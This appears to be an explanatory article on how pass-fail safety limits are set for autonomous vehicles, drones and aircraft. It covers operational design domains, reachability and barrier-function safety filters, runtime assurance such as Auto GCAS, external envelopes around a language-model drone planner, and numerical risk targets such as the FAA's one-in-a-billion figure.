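# Pass-Fail Boundaries for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems Across Mission Types

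## What a safety boundary is and what it decides

A safety boundary for an autonomous system is a limit on where, when or how the system may operate, or on how often it may fail. The people responsible call the system safe only if it stays within that limit. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions during a task without continuous human control, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery drone, a ship with no crew, a military ground vehicle or a software agent. The limit might be a distance from pedestrians, a wind speed, or a number of accidents per million hours. Some limits are programmed into the system and constrain it while it operates, and others are only written in a regulation or test plan.

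Conventional systems also need limits, but they have a human operator. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this operator as observing the conditions and adjusting the system to reach its objectives safely. An autonomous system has to do this itself, and somebody has to check beforehand that it can. That means writing down what could otherwise be left to an operator's common sense. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that we expect human decision makers to do what is "reasonable", which is very hard to turn into a set of requirements.

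### An underwater survey

Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, simulate a vehicle on a survey. It must reach one or more waypoints, keep clear of obstacles and no-go areas, and get to a recovery point with enough fuel left. The vehicle has no advance knowledge of the obstacles but can detect them with sonar, which has a range of 100 metres and a 120-degree field of view. The software holds the coordinates of the no-go areas from the start, but sonar cannot detect them, so the vehicle can avoid them only by knowing its own position. It estimates that position by inertial navigation, which uses the vehicle's measured motion and drifts as errors build up. The vehicle has just enough fuel to finish the job if it encounters few obstacles.

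A mission is a task together with its location, its conditions and the people it exposes to risk. Moving a survey to a harbour full of swimmers would make it a different mission, even with the same vehicle and the same number of waypoints.

Mullins and colleagues score a run by applying a threshold to each of several continuous quantities, such as the distance to a waypoint. A threshold is the value at which the verdict changes. If $d$ is the vehicle's closest distance to an obstacle and $\theta$ is the smallest distance the testers allow, the run scores 1 on that item when $d \geq \theta$ and 0 otherwise. A run in which $d$ is slightly below $\theta$ therefore scores the same as a collision. They then combine the item scores into two overall scores, mission success and safety success. Mission success means that the vehicle completed every objective, and safety success means that it violated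 no safety constraint, so it avoided the obstacles and no-go areas and reached the recovery point.

In one scenario, a pentagonal obstacle lies beside a narrow channel. The vehicle collides when the obstacle is at 0.80 on the map's horizontal scale. Moving the obstacle to 0.79, with no other change, closes the channel. The vehicle then has more room to manoeuvre and avoids the collision. Its software estimates that the detour is too long for the remaining fuel, so the vehicle abandons the waypoint and turns back towards the recovery point.

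The run at 0.79 is therefore a safety success and a mission failure. The reverse happens when a vehicle completes its whole survey but cuts across a no-go area on the way. A single grade would hide the difference. The two scores also don't show whether the vehicle *should* have turned back at 0.79. Mullins and colleagues give when to go home with the job unfinished as an example of a question that needs an engineer's judgement.

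A performance boundary is a region of test conditions, like the one between 0.79 and 0.80, where a small change in conditions produces a large change in outcome. Unlike a threshold, which someone chooses, a performance boundary results from how the software, the vehicle and the water interact, so testers have to search for it.

### Three verdicts

"Pass" and "fail" can refer to a single test run, a system's approval for use, or a mission that is about to start or already under way. People easily confuse these, and a good result on one is weaker evidence about the others than it seems.

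The scores above are verdicts on a run. They concern one trial, under one set of conditions, after the event.

Approval concerns runs that have not happened yet. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which went to a vote in June 2026, shows what evidence an authority may want. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and monitoring and reporting must continue after the cars are on the road. The draft is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July, and the text will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

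"Unreasonable risk" needs translating before anyone can test for it. ISO (2022), the international standards body, does this for road vehicles in its standard ISO 21448. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and calls a risk unreasonable when it is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". So there is a moral judgement at the bottom of the definition, and the engineering starts above it. Two terms do most of the work:

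- An acceptance criterion is the level of risk or performance at which a system is good enough to use. ISO's first example is a rate, one accident per so many kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. But the criterion need not be a rate. If a lane-keeping system sometimes tugs at the wheel when it should not, engineers can compare the tug with a gust of side wind, a disturbance of a size that drivers already cope with.
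- A validation target is the test result that lets a manufacturer argue that the system meets the criterion, for instance a set number of hours of driving with no hazardous behaviour. One criterion may need several targets.

*Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) also distinguishes the acceptance criterion, which helps determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable, from the validation target, which specifies how many hours or miles of testing are needed to show that it is. A system can meet the target and still fail the criterion if the test miles were too few or too easy.

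A criterion also means little without the conditions attached to it. Leahy and colleagues offer a sample requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of operation, in daylight, on major highways. Without "in daylight", the requirement would be much harder for the manufacturer to meet. The conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as place, weather, light and traffic, are usually called its operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from the car industry. ISO also includes the state of the vehicle, such as its speed and what its sensors can perceive.

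An ODD differs from a safety envelope, which is the set of states or actions that engineers count as safe. Daylight on a major highway can be part of an ODD. "Stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian", another example from Leahy and colleagues, marks one edge of a safety envelope. A car can be inside its ODD but outside its safety envelope, so people can get hurt even in the conditions the car was designed for.

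### Starting, continuing and stopping

Deciding whether a mission may start or continue now is separate from approval, and aviation has long kept the two apart. An aircraft's certified flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and other conditions in which the manufacturer has shown the authorities that it flies safely. The airline works inside a narrower operating envelope, which leaves room for gusts, wet runways and human error. As an invented example, suppose the manufacturer has shown that the aircraft can land safely in crosswinds of up to 35 knots. The airline might limit its crews to 25 knots, and to 15 on a short wet runway. A crew that landed in a 28-knot crosswind would break the airline's rule, even though the aircraft would be well within its capability. Diverting instead would cast no doubt on the aircraft's certificate, which stays the same from one flight to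 the next, because the decision to land depends on the wind at the time.

(The vocabulary is not uniform across industries. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, note that one ISO specification uses "operational envelope" for something close to an ODD that also covers operation under human control.)

When there is a crew on board, they make this decision. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (Mishra and Palanisamy, 2023) contrasts an ordinary autopilot with a delivery drone. The autopilot keeps the aircraft level and on course, and a human pilot takes over when the flight leaves its usual envelope. The drone has no pilot, so if gusts push it off its planned route, its own software has to respond and then find a clear patch of driveway to land on.

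Thieme and colleagues give the equivalent case for a car. Heavy rain that blinds the sensors puts the car outside its ODD, and if no human is standing by, the car must detect this and stop safely. A system's fallback is what it does when it can no longer carry out its task safely. The minimal risk condition is the stable state that the fallback aims to reach, such as being parked at the roadside.

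For cars, FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a taxonomy of automated-driving terms, defines the condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows the drafting of vehicle rules, records that draft text for the UN rules gives several possible end states: stopped in the lane, stopped on the shoulder, off the highway, or in the nearest parking spot. These are not equally safe, and the safest may be out of reach. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticised the definition in J3016, the industry's standard classification of driving automation, on these grounds. Under J3016, the characteristics of the condition vary with the failure, the ODD and the circumstances at the time. The Center proposed separate definitions for the state that a vehicle can *attain* and the state that people may *expect* of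 it.

A car that stops where it is meets the bare definition of a minimal risk condition, but it may still block other vehicles, including ambulances. In June 2022, as Thieme and colleagues recount, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. In September, another stopped on the streetcar tracks and delayed a streetcar carrying 140 passengers for seven minutes. Nobody was hurt in either incident, and the cars were inside their ODD.

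Other machines have different end states. The underwater vehicle heads for its recovery point, and an aircraft in flight cannot park. A limit also does not determine which fallback to choose. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects that a vehicle's brakes have weakened. The monitor can establish that the vehicle no longer meets its requirement, but it cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier from now on, keep to less hazardous conditions, or stop altogether.

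Handing control to a person is also a fallback, and it can fail when that person isn't paying attention. In the first recorded pedestrian death involving an automated driving system, in 2018, the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but neither predicted her path correctly nor slowed down. The design relied on the driver to step in, but Thieme and colleagues report that the driver was looking at a phone.

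### Why the same test can end differently

Pass-fail boundaries are harder to determine because a system can pass a test once and fail it the next time. When Mullins and colleagues ran one underwater vehicle scenario three times with realistic navigation errors, one run ended in complete success, one in safety success only and one in mission success only. Ocean currents push the vehicle about, and its estimate of its own position drifts. A few metres of drift make no difference in open water, but beside a no-go area they can turn a pass into a fail even though the vehicle's path has hardly changed.

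ISO 21448 exists because a car can behave dangerously even when it has no faults. The causes ISO names include failing to perceive the surroundings correctly and lacking robustness to varying sensor input or diverse environments. ISO adds that these causes matter particularly for systems that use machine learning.

Testers can only sample the conditions an autonomous system might face. The Department of Defense lists temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, winds, currents, sun angles and visibility, as well as terrain, bystanders, wildlife and enemy action. Ten factors with ten settings each make ten billion combinations, and the department estimates billions to trillions for an autonomous system.

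How far testers can generalize from a sample depends on whether the system behaves similarly in similar conditions, and components that learn from data weaken that assumption. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a vision system that has learned to stop at a certain shade of red instead of at stop signs. It would pass any test in which the only red object was a stop sign. If a system keeps learning in service, its test results are only a "snapshot". The department's example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces. Its operators might barely notice the change, but it would matter a good deal on brown terrain. Few systems learn in this way yet. Software updates are much more common and raise a similar problem, because the existing test results are for the previous version. Testers respond with regression testing, which means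 rerunning old tests after a change to see whether the system still passes.

Engineers and regulators disagree about what kind of safety boundary autonomous systems should have. Some want fixed limits on what the system may do, with a simple monitor that enforces them during operation. Others want a maximum rate of harm and evidence that the system stays below it. Another proposal requires the system to do at least as well as a competent and careful human. Those who distrust any single boundary prefer a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which reviewers examine as a whole. Some think the limit should tighten when the weather, the sensors or the surroundings get worse and loosen when they improve.

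## The case for fixed limits enforced during operation

Many control engineers and formal-methods researchers (computer scientists who use mathematical proof to check programs and machines) think that safety limits should be based on physics. A car needs a certain distance to stop, regardless of its planning software, and an aircraft needs a certain height to pull out of a dive. Engineers can calculate that distance or height, write a small program to monitor it, and let the program override everything else on board.

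Enforcing fixed limits during operation is attractive because nobody then has to understand the planner completely. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the small program enforcing the limits does not become harder to check as the planner grows more complex. Engineers also don't need to repeat that check when the planner changes, whereas a software update puts ordinary test results in doubt. Engineers still want some confidence in the planner itself.

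### States from which a system can stay safe

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour is still obeying the rule "do not hit the wall", but nothing can stop it from breaking the rule. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state in which the rule currently holds, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the car can keep obeying the rule for ever. A useful limit has to mark the edge of the safe set, because at the edge of the constraint set it is too late to brake.

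For the car and the wall, finding that edge takes one line of algebra. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed towards it and $b$ the hardest braking the car can manage. The car needs $v^2/2b$ to stop, so

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

is the distance left over if it brakes as hard as it can. The safe set is every combination of $d$ and $v$ for which $h \geq 0$. With braking of 4 m/s², a car doing 20 m/s is inside the safe set at 51 metres from the wall and outside it at 49.

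A set like this is control invariant, meaning that some way of controlling the system will keep it inside the set indefinitely. The set's size depends on the controls as well as the surroundings, so worn brakes shrink it even though the wall hasn't moved. It also depends on having somewhere safe to end up, such as a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft or a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

### Working backwards from the accident

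Most systems are too complicated for one line of algebra. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis starts from the accident and works backwards. Engineers first mark the failure set, for instance every position inside an obstacle. They then compute the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which the system cannot be sure of avoiding the failure set, even with the best possible control. The calculation is a game between the controller and disturbances such as wind. If $l(x)$ is the distance from state $x$ to the failure set (negative inside it), $u$ the control and $w$ the disturbance, the value of the game is

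$$V(x) = \inf_{w}\,\sup_{u}\,\min_{t \geq 0}\, l(x(t)).$$

The value $V(x)$ is the system's smallest margin from failure, starting from state $x$, under the best avoiding control and the worst disturbance within assumed bounds. States with $V(x) \leq 0$ make up the backward reachable tube. A safety filter leaves the planner's commands unchanged while $V$ is positive and switches to the best avoiding action when $V$ reaches zero.

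The proof that the filter is safe and as unobtrusive as possible assumes that it can act at the exact instant when $V$ reaches zero, but a robot's computer updates its commands only at intervals. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, simulated a robot moving at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles, with a planner designed to ignore them. With updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, the standard filter kept only 5 to 11 runs out of 100 free of collisions, even with perfect knowledge of the robot's position, because the robot crossed the edge of the tube between updates. Most of the collisions were shallow, with a median depth of 16 to 46 millimetres depending on the interval.

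Borquez then enlarged the tube to include every state from which the robot could reach the original tube within a single update. Between 67 and 86 runs out of 100 now stayed safe, a large improvement. But up to a third of the runs still failed, even though the paper contains a proof that the enlarged tube guarantees safety. According to Borquez, they failed because the enlarged tube still relies on a value function that assumes continuous control.

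Reachability also takes a lot of computation. Borquez's robot has only three state variables (two for position and one for heading), but its computation uses a grid of about five million points. Each additional variable multiplies that number.

### Barrier functions

A filter that does nothing until the last moment and then acts with full force can cause jerky motion. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, consider this abrupt switching unsuitable for real systems. Control barrier functions enforce the same kind of edge more gently. They use a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, like the leftover distance above, and limit how fast $h$ may fall.

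Suppose the system's state changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call $h$ a control barrier function if, at every state,

$$\sup_{u \in U}\ \nabla h(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) \;\geq\; -\alpha(h(x)).$$

- $x$ is the state, such as position and speed, and $u$ is the control input, chosen from the set $U$ of inputs that the machine can produce.
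- $f(x)$ describes how the state changes by itself, and $g(x)$ how the input changes it.
- $\nabla h(x)$ is the gradient of $h$, which gives how much $h$ changes for a small change in each part of the state. Multiplied by the state's rate of change, $f(x) + g(x)u$, it gives the rate at which $h$ itself changes.
- $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. It sets how fast $h$ may fall at a given margin from the edge.
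- $\sup$ stands for the best value that any available input can achieve, so the condition asks for at least one input that is good enough.

At the edge of the safe set, the right-hand side is zero, so $h$ cannot fall further and the system cannot leave. Ames and colleagues prove that a sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out, the same controller drives it back. The filter picks the input closest to the planner's command among those that satisfy the inequality.

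In the wall example, a car travelling at 10 m/s with maximum braking of 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to stop. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the inequality allows it to accelerate at up to 3.5 m/s² when it is 50 metres from the wall. At the same speed, it must brake at 2 m/s² or more at 22.5 metres and at the full 4 m/s² at 12.5 metres. A reachability filter would not have intervened until 12.5 metres.

Finding a suitable $h$ is difficult because real controls have limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution used on a modified F-16 fighter. The computer repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state. If the simulated turn stays within every limit and ends in a known safe condition, the present state is safe, and the smallest margin during the turn serves as $h$. The system, Guardrails, then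 mixes the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup's share is $\lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}$, where $\beta$ is a tuning constant, so it is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin falls to 0.

In September 2024 a pilot deliberately tried to fly the aircraft through a geofence (an invisible wall around a block of airspace), past an altitude floor and ceiling, and beyond a load limit of 4 g. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed inside the geofence and the altitude limits, but the measured load exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators behave in more complicated ways than the modeled ones. Those runs would fail under a strict 4 g threshold. The researchers suggest limiting the command to slightly less than the real limit or using a better model of the actuators.

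### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for driving in traffic, where the obstacles are moving vehicles controlled by other drivers. It was developed by Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) concede that no car can be guaranteed never to be in an accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* an accident. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, much as the reference driver models describe a competent human driver mathematically.

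The simplest rule is not to hit anyone from behind. In the worst case, the car in front brakes hard, and the car behind takes a while to respond and happens to be accelerating in the meantime. The smallest safe gap is then

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time and $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during it. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

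Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for cars in a line. It also proves that the rule is optimal within its model.

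The rule sets a precise limit, but if the rear car's braking is 3 m/s² instead of 4, the safe gap becomes about 58.8 metres. A car following at 50 metres would then fail instead of pass, even if nothing visible on the road had changed.

A manufacturer can measure its own car's brakes, but the rear car cannot measure how hard the particular car in front can brake. If that car brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer holds and the cars may collide. Engineers could reduce this risk by assuming a very large value for the front car's braking. In the extreme case, the front car stops instantly, the last term disappears and the gap grows to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think this would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the numbers, perhaps with different values for wet or icy roads, which would be a step towards limits that change with conditions. People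 still have to decide how bad a driver the rule should allow for, even though physics determines its form.

### Monitor, switch and backup

Runtime assurance is the usual way to build such a limit into a machine. It works in a loop:

1. The planner, or a human operator, proposes a command.
2. A monitor checks whether the system would remain in its safe set.
3. If so, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
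4. If not, the switch hands control to a backup controller, which engineers have verified beforehand and which does something simple, such as braking or levelling the wings.
5. The switch returns control when it is safe to do so. An "unlatched" design does this as soon as the monitor is satisfied, and a "latched" one waits for a separate condition, such as a completed manoeuvre or a person's approval.

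ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes how to use a monitor and a trusted backup to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions that developers cannot fully verify by the usual methods.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does the same for human pilots of fighter aircraft. It entered service on the F-16 in autumn 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

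The system continually projects the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a buffer. If the path meets the buffer, the system starts the recovery. On the F-16 it always uses the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. A manoeuvre optimised for each situation might sometimes work better, but a single manoeuvre is easier to verify, and pilots trust it because it matches their training.

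One rescue shows that the method can work in a real emergency, but not how often it does. Auto GCAS is also less absolute than the phrase "non-negotiable limit" suggests. Its main requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. It stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order, though it looks odd for a collision avoidance system, was critical to the system's acceptance.

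### Hard limits around a language model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are obvious candidates for fixed limits because their plans can be useful but are sometimes plainly wrong. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) use one to plan searches for missing people. When a drone's camera picks out an object, the model judges whether it is a clue and suggests where to look next. In one example, they asked the model twice whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist on a red one, and it gave opposite answers.

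They therefore put a safety envelope around the planner: a minimum altitude, a maximum distance from home, geofences and a battery reserve. No plan may override these limits, whatever justification the model generates. Evidence for the envelope itself is limited so far because their simulation left out take-off and collision avoidance to save time.

Even a perfect envelope of this kind would not ensure that a drone's plan suits its mission. A drone can keep to its altitude, stay inside its geofence and land with battery to spare after searching the wrong valley. In *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), from the same group, argue that physical limits in general cannot rule out plans that are physically safe but wrong for the mission because they contradict the evidence or waste scarce drones.

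The proposed remedy is a second limit, the cognition envelope, which checks the decision from outside the language model. It estimates how likely the missing person is to be in each patch of ground by multiplying how reachable the patch is in the time elapsed by how strongly features such as trails and shorelines attract people of that kind. The envelope then ranks the model's proposed search area against the alternatives. It accepts a plan that ranks high enough, refers a borderline one to a human and rejects a poor one. A separate check assesses how much time and power the plan would use.

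Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tried this on ten search missions, half of them adapted from real cases. When the clue lay in a plausible place, the envelope approved 53 per cent of the plans, referred 43 per cent and rejected 5 per cent. When the clue was far from where the person was last seen, it approved 26 per cent and rejected 44 per cent. The envelope responds to distance, elapsed time and barriers such as rivers. The figures don't show whether it responds correctly, because they only measure how well the plans agreed with a probability model, and a real clue can turn up in an unlikely place.

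Approvals rose once the researchers updated the probabilities to account for the clue. That is reasonable if the clue is genuine, but the update depends on the language model's judgment that the clue is relevant. An error in that judgment would affect both the plan and the check on the plan. The paper lists overlapping evidence among its open problems, along with "verifying the verifier". Stopping distances are easier to check independently because they don't depend on interpreting a clue such as a lost mitten.

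### Caution, wrong numbers and false alarms

Critics of enforced limits say that a limit set for the worst case will often stop a system that was in no danger. Singletary and colleagues saw some of this on the F-16, where Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, though they could have tuned it to act later. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft also bobbed gently up and down as control passed between the pilot and Guardrails. Fixing this would have required taking more authority from the pilot.

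To avoid nuisance recoveries, the designers of Auto GCAS measured how long pilots would wait before pulling up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated their anxiety and the timing of the recovery. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. This method suits a system that backs up a pilot, but a delivery drone has no pilot whose comfort could set the figure.

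Wrong numbers are harder to deal with. The standard reply is to calculate a safe set that remains safe for every disturbance within some bound. That helps, but someone has to choose the bound, and a wide one makes the system more cautious. This method also doesn't help if the monitor is wrong about where things are. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, discuss an automatic emergency brake that must always bring the car from one safe state to another. They point out that the safe set is uncertain in an open environment, and that the sensors may miss an object or detect one that isn't there. A limit on following distance can't protect a car from a vehicle its sensors haven't detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle this separately, by using at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object.

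A "ghost" object causes the opposite problem, an unnecessary emergency stop, which can hurt people on a busy road. How much false alarms matter depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with lift doors. Doors that reopen for nobody are a minor irritation, so their designers can accept many false alarms in order never to miss a person. In a fighter, a false alarm interrupts the mission. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off.

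A designer who makes the monitor less sensitive to avoid false alarms will miss more real emergencies. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that developers need studies to determine acceptable rates for both kinds of error. Developers must therefore decide how often a limit may fail, even when it is derived from physics and enforced by a machine.

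## The case for a numerical risk target

Many risk analysts and regulators would start by deciding how often a system may fail. They judge an autonomous system by how often it harms people, so they think the line between safe and unsafe should be a rate, such as deaths per hour of operation.

A rate counts harm from every cause, including the crashes with undetected road users that a limit on following distance can't prevent. There is also a political argument for rates. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, report that road authorities want results they can explain to politicians and the public, and most people already understand the idea of risk.

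### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has used numerical targets for decades. In the early years, authorities mainly asked whether an aircraft could survive a single fault. Designers then added more and more systems that could bring the aircraft down if they failed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not want the chance of disaster to grow with them, and in 1982 it began attaching probabilities to failures. Its current guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts "failure conditions" by how bad their effects are:

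| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

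The figures in the table are approximate. For the two most serious classes, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the figure listed.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how analysts arrived at one in a billion. They attributed a tenth of accidents to aircraft systems, which came to four accidents per 10 million flight hours. To improve on that rate, they set a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour, for all systems combined. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target by 100 gives $10^{-9}$ per hour for each condition.

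The figure applies to one failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft of the same type each fly 60,000 hours, a failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.06 times on average in those 60 million hours. That fits the FAA's description of a catastrophic failure as one that is not expected to occur during the life of all aircraft of the type. But a hundred such conditions would cause about six accidents.

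A low calculated probability isn't enough by itself. With narrow exceptions, no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely. The FAA also doesn't accept a calculated probability of $10^{-9}$ if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Hidden faults need a further limit. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of rules dating from 1970, explains that the old rules could allow an aircraft with an undetected fault that would cause a disaster after just one more failure. In a worked example in the guidance, the chance that a hidden fault is present is 4 in 1,000, and the chance of the second failure during a 2.5-hour flight is 1 in 4 million. The combined probability is one in a billion per flight, but the design does not comply because the chance of the hidden fault exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000.

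The one-in-a-billion figure doesn't cover every fatal hazard on an aircraft. The FAA deals separately with airframe strength, stall behaviour and engine bursts. It also exempts evacuation equipment, because evacuations vary too much to determine the probabilities, and requires particular design features instead. The FAA says its values are not accident-rate goals. They date from the Concorde programme, and the FAA has kept them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

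For autonomous systems, the largest gap in the original calculation is probably its omission of pilot error. It excluded the nine-tenths of accidents that analysts did not attribute to aircraft systems. When software replaces the pilot, a misjudgement that would once have counted as pilot error becomes system behaviour, even if no component has failed.

### Four ways to choose the number

Aviation's figure came from the accident record of its time and a wish to improve on it, but there are other starting points. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list four principles that ISO 21448 offers for setting an acceptance criterion:

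- GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing systems.
- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) limits the risk to an individual. It takes a baseline death rate from the age group in which that rate is lowest, and lets a new system add only a small fraction. The figures usually quoted are a baseline of 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and an allowance of one-twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000.
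- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) requires the people responsible to keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost far more than the reduction is worth.
- Positive risk balance requires the system to cause less harm overall than what it replaces. For cars, Op den Camp and de Gelder take the comparison to be a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver.

An invented example shows how these can conflict. A town with no bus service plans to run driverless minibuses for 100,000 hours a year. Analysts expect them to cause 0.02 deaths a year, or one every 50 years. Minibuses with human drivers, like those in the next town, would cause 0.01 deaths a year on the same routes. The car trips that the service would replace cause 0.05. The risk from the minibuses is spread evenly over 10,000 people. An extra camera on each vehicle would cut the expected deaths to 0.012 a year and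 cost €2,000 a year in total. The town normally spends up to €2 million on road safety for each death prevented.

| Principle | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | 0.02 deaths a year, against 0.01 with human drivers | Fail |
| MEM | 2 in a million per person per year, against a limit of 10 in a million | Pass |
| ALARP | €250,000 per death prevented by the camera, against €2 million | Fail until the town fits the camera |
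| Positive risk balance | 0.02 deaths a year, against 0.05 in cars | Pass |

With the camera, the service satisfies ALARP but still fails GAMAB. An attendant on every minibus might halve the remaining deaths, but at €1.5 million a year this would cost €250 million per death prevented, so ALARP would not require attendants. The MEM result depends on how many people share the risk. If 1,000 people shared it instead of 10,000, each would face a risk of 20 in a million and the original service would fail MEM.

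### From benchmark to test target

A principle still has to become something engineers can test. Betschinske and colleagues explain how ISO 21448 does this, using the example of automatic emergency braking, where a car that brakes for an object that isn't there may be hit from behind.

1. Engineers identify the hazardous behaviour, in this case unintended braking. They can drop a behaviour from the analysis if its hazards are harmless or generally controllable. Each remaining behaviour needs its own benchmark and criterion.
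2. They choose a benchmark. The standard's example is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions.
3. They derive the acceptance criterion. Dividing the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions. If, to invent some figures, drivers cover 600 billion kilometres and have 300,000 such collisions, the average is 2 million kilometres. With a safety factor of 2, the criterion becomes no more than one unintended braking per 4 million kilometres.
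4. They turn the criterion into a validation target, such as a test distance and the number of unintended brakings allowed in it. The distance has to be well over 4 million kilometres, because a worse system might get that far by luck.

The benchmark in this example is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. It is too strict because the criterion treats an unintended braking that hurts nobody the same as a collision, which most drivers would consider more serious. It is too lenient because Betschinske and colleagues interpret the criterion as a positive risk balance, in which the system must not cause more collisions than it could prevent. Real emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision, so a system that only just meets the criterion might do more harm than good.

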